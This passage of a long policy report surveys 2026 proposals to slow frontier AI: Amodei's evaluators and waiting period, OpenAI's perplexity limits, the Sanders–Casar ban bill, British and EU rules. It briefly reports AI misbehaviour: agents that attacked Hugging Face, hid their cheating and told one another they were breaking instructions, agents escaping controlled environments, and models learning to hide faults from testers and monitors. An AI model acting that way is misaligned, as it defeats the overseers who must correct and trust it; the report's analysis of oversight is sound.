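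The signatories argued that society might need to buy time if automated research outran people's ability to understand or control its results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no system yet exists for slowing them all down together. Preparing such a system while the need is still uncertain is a much smaller commitment than slowing down, which probably explains why so many people could sign. Their personal comments varied more. Leo Gao, of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

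Fist and colleagues responded with a more cautious plan. They argue that any policy should have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small, and should not put careful laboratories at a disadvantage. They would start by improving the government's knowledge of automated research and funding better verification technology. If automation then passed a dangerous threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research into safety work, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They remain unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. Their plan is compatible with the employees' request, since both involve preparing for a slowdown without committing anyone to it.

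### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

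This is close to Belrose's argument for not pausing in 2023. The same reasoning could justify waiting longer, because the models of 2028 will presumably be more instructive still, but developers can't wait for the most instructive model if it might also be the one that escapes. Pachocki also expects stronger models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make them harder to study in one respect. If he is right, the best time to slow down is after models begin to show the faults that matter but before they learn to hide them. Amodei seems to think that time has come.

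Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists from an organisation such as METR with lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own rules, report incidents and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who could read internal records and question staff would be much more likely to notice a broken promise than one who could only test a model before release, but the company would still decide whether to continue.

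Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI followed, but neither has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes this partly to the need to protect intellectual property, which makes full access awkward and expensive even for a company with no other reason to withhold information.

Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress". He says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He wants companies to start setting voluntary standards while legislators work on binding ones.

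The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. At the same time, Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants to stop rivals from stealing models or distilling them (training another model on their answers) without permission.

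Gan's model supports part of this combination, because a leader whose advances are harder to copy can slow down for longer. But the same measures could make China less willing to cooperate, because it would have to accept a permanent disadvantage in exchange for a safer race. Senior Chinese advisers have since rejected a slowdown.

The Indian Express reports that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and that Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call. Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

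### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for American legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must have the models tested and audited.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers must pace the frontier.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had already set out a detailed version of the first two. Developers would publish regular risk reports and use independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system modelled on aircraft inspection, in which a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would test for dangers in cybersecurity and biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other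 dangers worse. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious security incident. The rules would cover only companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either had over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

Amodei wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal law in most areas. He also opposes any weakening of liability, so a company that followed the law could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. These positions make it harder to dismiss his principles as a bargain by Anthropic to accept light federal rules and escape stricter ones.

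### How the waiting period works

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. The wait would give people time to study each model before developers used it to build the next, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

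Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei said the company might lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

An example shows how much time each version would add. Suppose building a successor takes 180 days with the current model's help and 90 with the new model's. Researchers continue at the old speed during the waiting period and switch to the new model when it ends. The last column shows how many generations could be built in a year if each model could build its successor instantly.

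| Waiting period | Time to build the successor | Maximum generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 97 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 120 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 135 days | 4 |

The rule has a modest effect at today's speeds because work continues while the new model waits. Its effect grows as AI gets faster and would be greatest in an intelligence explosion, when models might otherwise succeed one another every few days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would do little to prevent such an explosion. It would still allow 26 generations a year, far too many for people to study properly, so the voluntary version is mainly useful as practice.

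The rule also depends on what counts as a new frontier model and as safety research. A company could improve a model in many small steps and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. It could also use the exemption for work that also made models more capable. Teaching a model to notice its own mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and better at research. An embedded evaluator could examine such cases, but a law would still need to specify who decides them.

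The waiting period restricts only the rate of progress, so it doesn't set a point at which AI has become too powerful. Four generations a year, each much more capable than the last, would still lead to superintelligence.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he wants this soon partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

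He also argues that the risk of AI causing disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern it, so it isn't fixed. He thinks a careful company can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic hires somebody who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies often become more interested in the practice. He admits that being the leading company strengthens this influence but also speeds up the field.

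Zvi replies that the first reason applies only if America or Anthropic pauses without China, so he asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone if one were possible. The answer would show how much of the case against a pause depends on China. Zvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would discover that it couldn't. This makes the promise to stop weaker than it sounds, because a developer that misunderstood its model badly enough to be in danger might also fail to notice that it should stop.

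### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, would limit the level AI reaches, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI gets there.

OpenAI wants two principles to guide common standards. The first is that superintelligence should exceed human intelligence only within limits, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Society could raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The second is staged development, with proof of safeguards at each capability threshold. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

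Altman, who wrote the proposal with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", NDTV Profit reports. He called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

In his essay of 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would set the limit partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or computer code.

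At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score would be 0 for a perfect predictor, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. The table converts OpenAI's scores into typical probabilities, assuming that the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

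| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in the score seem to accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki recalls that when OpenAI upgraded to a model scoring about 0.76, it began getting solutions to long-standing mathematical questions one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, with many better pretraining methods arriving in quick succession. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that they would keep pace. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and he doesn't propose that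 range as the limit.

### What perplexity can and cannot measure

Better algorithms don't weaken a limit on perplexity in the way they weaken a limit on training compute. An algorithm that improved pretraining would also lower perplexity, so the model would still reach the limit, just as it would if its developer had bought more chips. A METR employee quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. A company can also measure perplexity during training and stop a run that gets too close to the limit.

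Its greatest weakness is that it measures only pretraining. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all the progress in between came from later training and teaching models to reason before answering. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed OpenAI to go as far as GPT-5.2 without noticing any change. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants other measurements as well.

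Mint's *Explained* lists his other reservations: developers use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its internal code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of its graph may reflect how the company measured the scores. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

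Some of these problems look solvable. Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison works because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, so that companies that divide text differently could also compare their models. An independent body would still need to keep the test data secret, because a model trained on it would score too well, and a developer that knew its contents could leave similar material out of training to lower its score.

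A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't measure ability relative to people. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, but we can't tell from a score of 0.7 whether a model is twice or a thousand times as capable as a human expert. Perplexity might help to enforce such a limit, but someone would have to set the limit first.

OpenAI's requirements for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. Developers now monitor models partly with programs that read their written reasoning. OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable, and Pachocki suggests a successor to these programs as one possible milestone. Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because a developer that can't see what a model is doing can't tell whether its other safeguards work.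 But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He also doesn't give a first limit or a date.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026, though none of the delays stopped either company altogether.

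| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks, disclosed in August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Began in September; its November statement gives no length |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
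| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. Amodei attributed the training delay to a wish for stricter standards and denied that any incident had caused it. According to The Straits Times, the company moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a concrete example of how a laboratory can use the extra time, though the total doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

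Meanwhile, the laboratories kept releasing new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Despite Google DeepMind's support for a slower pace, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

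### Too weak

Zvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to evade them. The leading laboratories already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements without being honest about the danger. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. A legal duty to test a model achieves little unless somebody can stop the company when the results are bad. The agency in Anthropic's June framework could do that, but the voluntary measures give nobody that power.

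The delays are also small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic now advances 1.9 times as fast as before, stopping all its work for six weeks a year would reduce that to about 1.7 times. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model's training, so the effect on its pace was probably smaller. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

Congress may also have little time to pass a waiting period. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such extrapolations are unreliable, and METR itself was unsure what might slow progress. But if this one is roughly right, Congress would have to act within months for the waiting period to be in force when it was most needed.

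### Too convenient

Other critics think the companies are acting in their own interest. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. In October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, which it listed as a business risk. It went public on 19 November, and 11 days later Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible behaviour.

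Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place, since a false statement to investors would be illegal. The timing is a reason to distrust the publicity more than the delay itself. A second passage in the same filing, quoted in Zvi's post on perplexity, is more awkward for Anthropic because it says that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". But Anthropic probably lost a large part of its lead by holding back Mythos for four months, which is hard to explain as marketing. OpenAI also describes its September pause as a real competitive setback.

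Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker that large laboratories can afford the lawyers to comply with new rules and will use those rules to keep competitors out. He adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but neglects the officials who would control it.

The revenue and research thresholds in Anthropic's framework largely protect small companies like Le Pogam's, at least until one becomes big enough to compete at the frontier. The waiting period could even help challengers if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as it does in Anthropic's version. A company still behind the frontier could then use its new model immediately while the leader waited. His worry about officials is harder to answer, because an agency that can extend a waiting period could use that power to favour one company over another. Anthropic's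 critics on the other side want the agency to have even more power, because they doubt that anything weaker would stop a company from taking a dangerous next step.

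## Legislators' proposals in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Critics of the laboratories' proposals wanted a public agency strong enough to stop a company from taking a dangerous next step. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would create one and halt work on the most advanced AI until the agency was ready. A British bill introduced two weeks earlier would make developing superintelligence a crime. The European Union already has a law on the most capable models, but it allows developers to keep building them.

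### What Sanders and Casar would stop

The American bill would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. It would also impose a moratorium on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the moratorium would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

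After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The moratorium would therefore give way to staged development under government control.

Both opponents and supporters of the moratorium could manipulate its exit condition. A president who opposed it could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules, while a Senate that supported it could refuse to confirm the department's head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later but had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. If the new department also took a year to open, that would use up the full 12 months for which a leading country can stop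 alone in Gan's model.

Under the bill, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and stop doing business permanently.

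The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar want to use export controls for the same purpose.

### Precursors that may already exist

The bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call says these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the sponsors' press release as reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

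Some current models probably have at least one of these characteristics. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's weapons threshold. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Almost any chatbot can deceive people by writing a convincing scam email when asked.

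The sources differ on what would happen to a system that has a precursor. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could repair its model and keep it. If the law banned every system able to deceive people, the precursor clause would affect far more products than the ban on superintelligence.

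### "Match" and "exceed"

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Their early summary included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, and according to Stan, the bill's text also requires a system to do better than humans.

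Existing systems could well meet the earlier test. Suppose a court compared a leading model with an ordinary adult at translating a contract, debugging a program, explaining a medical study, solving a geometry problem and drafting a complaint to a landlord. The model would match or beat most people at all five, and such different tasks could easily count as a broad range. If the court used a specialist for each task, the model might lose several comparisons. The summary didn't specify which human to compare the system with, so the sponsors could have unintentionally banned products already on sale.

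The wording in the bill is much better. A system that only matched people would no longer count as superintelligent, though it would still need a charter if its training had taken enough computation. "Most" is also a stricter test than "a broad range". But the definition still leaves open whether the human used for comparison is typical or outstanding, and how to count domains, since programming could be one domain or twenty. Vague wording is a particular problem in a criminal law, because American courts can strike down an offence if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

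A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, but the press release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is sensible, because a model that only wrote effective propaganda might be said to undermine a government. The test is still hard to apply, because nobody can safely let a system try to do these things. Prosecutors would have to rely on tests of narrower abilities, which is presumably why the bill lists precursors.

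### What 10²⁵ operations would catch

The computing threshold is far more precise. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, which is about twice the limit. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers that it believed had passed 10²⁵ operations. The moratorium would therefore affect every leading laboratory and several less advanced companies.

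The proposal would mainly affect the next generation of chatbots. Tom's Guide points out that it would not automatically take existing ones away from their users. DeepSeek's V3 would have been small enough to fall outside the proposal's limits, although it performed about as well as some much larger models when it came out in December 2024.

The threshold's main weakness is that the law could stop somebody from repeating GPT-4's original training run but let them build something much stronger. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since GPT-4's release, a developer could match GPT-4 in 2026 with about 7 × 10²³ operations. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of six times a year, it would need only about 9 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the threshold. At the lower rate, a developer that stayed just below the threshold of 10²⁵ could train a model that would have needed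 14 times GPT-4's computation in 2023. At the higher rate, the figure is 108 times.

The yearly adjustment of the threshold would help once the department had a head to make it, but it might not help during the moratorium. Developers would also have a strong reason to spend the moratorium making smaller training runs more efficient, since they could sell the results without waiting for the department.

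A compute threshold of 10²⁵ would leave less room than one of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ for an unexpectedly efficient training method to produce a dangerous model legally. But most of the models the lower threshold would cover are not especially powerful by 2026 standards. Sanders and Casar could reduce this problem by combining the threshold with a test of what each model can do.

### The argument in Washington

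Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Sanders said superintelligence might cause disasters such as an accident on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

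Sanders's office argued that companies had promised to halt if their technology became too hard to operate safely, but had taken no meaningful steps to back this up. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had disclosed a two-week halt to some training in August. The office was right, however, that no law obliged OpenAI to halt again.

President Trump takes almost the opposite view. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", as Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports. He also said that America was leading China "by a lot". Sanders thinks that Trump understands little about the issue and that he worries mainly about the economic cost of slowing down.

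If the American lead is that large, the case against a short pause is weaker, because the country could stop for a while and stay ahead. But the bill sets no deadline for ending its moratorium, and the most common objection in Congress is that China would continue in the meantime. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

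Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Americans could do the same with China. This is a good argument for talking to China, but a weaker one for stopping American development first. The treaty, signed in 1987, required both countries to destroy missiles. The bill would stop American developers immediately and then seek an agreement, so China could wait to see how long the moratorium lasted before offering anything. A moratorium that began only when China accepted similar limits would avoid this problem, but it might never take effect.

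Some people who worry about superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He favours an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

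The administration has preferred voluntary measures. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that he presented it as a way for the companies to "self-police". Auditors may find problems that a company would rather ignore, but the accord has no legal force, so it could not force a company to stop. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

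In American politics, an "AI moratorium" can also mean a freeze on state AI laws or on new data centres. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes a late attempt by congressional Republicans in November 2025 to override state AI laws. Sanders proposed a freeze on new data centres in March 2026 in his bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*.

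### The bill's prospects

The bill remains in committee, Tom's Guide reports. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. If it has not passed by the time the Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

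A law requiring tests has a better chance of passing than a ban. The Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a testing law a year before Sanders and Casar made their proposal. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments.

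The Sanders–Casar bill may influence the 2028 presidential campaign. Two possible Democratic candidates acted on AI the same month. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both measures are closer to regulation than to a moratorium, so Democrats who support restraining AI do not necessarily support stopping its development.

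### Britain's route to a bill

British ministers were more willing than Trump to treat superintelligence as a possible danger. In December 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that there was considerable uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". His answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the AI Security Institute the job of building an evidence base on the risks but didn't commit the government to a new law.

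Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records a debate on AI safety opened by the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed. The following month Lord Fairfax, who had secured a debate in the House of Lords, asked the government to protect humanity from risks including extinction. He feared that there might be only about five years left to act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

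Miotti's group, ControlAI, then worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel to propose a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and could challenge an order in the High Court (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Eleven MPs supported the amendment. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar one in the Lords.

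The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a kill switch would work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. This is too strong, since a British switch could stop an attack launched from a British data centre, but it would not stop a system that ran in Virginia or had already copied itself there. A kill switch is also an emergency measure rather than a moratorium, because developers could keep building stronger models until something went wrong.

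### A crime of building superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. He told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, and that one built in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

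The bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, rather than by comparison with human intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. This avoids arguments about how many human tasks an AI must perform to qualify. But the verbs are broad. A hacking model that helped criminals circumvent the police might qualify if it seriously damaged Britain's security, though few people would call it superintelligent.

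ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from before the bill's introduction, sets out three kinds of precursor and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What it includes | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human control | Require developers to take precautions against improving them |
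| Accelerants | AI that carries out AI research with "material autonomy" | Forbid work towards it |

Under the draft, ministers would collect information about computing power, but the offences would depend on what developers were doing with it, not on a threshold like 10²⁵. This copes better with improving algorithms, because building a forbidden system more efficiently would still be an offence. It also makes the law harder to follow, because a developer can calculate in advance how much computation it will use but may not know whether a new model will be better at manipulation.

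Under the rule on automated research, which is unusually precise, an AI has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and nobody has specified or approved them before each important stage. A researcher could still use AI to write code and suggest experiments, as long as a person approved the plan before each of these stages. Most of the assistance that METR found at Anthropic would probably remain legal. However, a company could technically comply while AI did the research if people approved plans that nobody understood.

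The draft is much stricter on hacking. It counts deliberately improving a model's ability to break into computers autonomously as facilitating superintelligence, and intending to produce benefits is no defence. A British company that trained a model to find security flaws so that hospitals could repair them might commit an offence. The same skill would help a rogue AI escape, as the draft's supporters could point out, but banning such training would leave defenders dependent on models built abroad.

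Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it continued. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion a year, that would be up to £10 billion, plus nearly £14 million a day. A court would order the destruction of the model, its training data and the related hardware unless somebody needed them as evidence. The law would also bind the government, so the army could not build a superintelligence.

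Britain can't prevent superintelligence by itself, and the most important British developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company that could move the work elsewhere. The bill's sponsors accept that an international ban is needed, and the bill would oblige the government to seek one. The domestic offence would at least show other countries that Britain was prepared to accept the limits it was asking of them, but Britain would also be giving up the most advanced work of its best-known AI laboratory before anyone else had promised to do the same.

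### The government and the human rights committee

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. According to Sobel, over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but they may not all support a ban.

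The government said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was still "exploring" narrower measures against threats to national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but backbench MPs' bills rarely become law without government support.

In the same month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which consists of MPs and peers, called for a single regulator and a new AI bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. Such a bill could cover much more of the harm AI does now, such as unfair decisions and intrusive surveillance, and it might attract MPs who find extinction implausible. But a company could respect everyone's privacy and still build a system it couldn't control, so the proposal would restrain AGI research only if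 the new regulator had powers over development.

Labour had promised comprehensive AI legislation under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, but had not delivered it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government was presenting Britain as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Until the government chooses those risks, it will find it hard to write a capability threshold and even harder to write an exit condition.

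### How the EU regulates without a pause

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the same training threshold as the American bill, 10²⁵ operations, but for a different purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

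The developer of such a model must test it, which includes trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need a licence and may continue training while meeting these requirements. The table compares the EU's use of the threshold with other uses.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it |
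|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train the model |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | 10²⁵ | Development stops until the department is ready, then needs approval |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces its risks |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10²⁵, plus large AI revenue or research spending | Independent evaluators test the model, and an agency may block it |
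| A bill before the Illinois General Assembly | 10²⁶, or over $100 million of computing | The model counts as a "frontier model" |

A low threshold does much less harm under the EU's system than under the American bill. If the EU's threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to produce some unnecessary paperwork and may be able to get an exemption. Under the American bill's moratorium, the same mistake could stop a useful product for years. But a dangerous model above the AI Act's threshold would still exist, and the law would depend on its developer to find the danger and report it honestly.

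The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the Act allows a government to stop a particular product. These powers apply mainly when a model reaches the European market, so a company that kept its best model for internal research might avoid much of the law.

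A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to consider loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This is close to staged development, though each company makes the first judgement about its own model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

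In Brussels, the most prominent request for a pause came from businesses that wanted to pause AI regulation. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked the EU to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years because they found the rules unclear and burdensome. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule the following month.

### What legislators asked the experts

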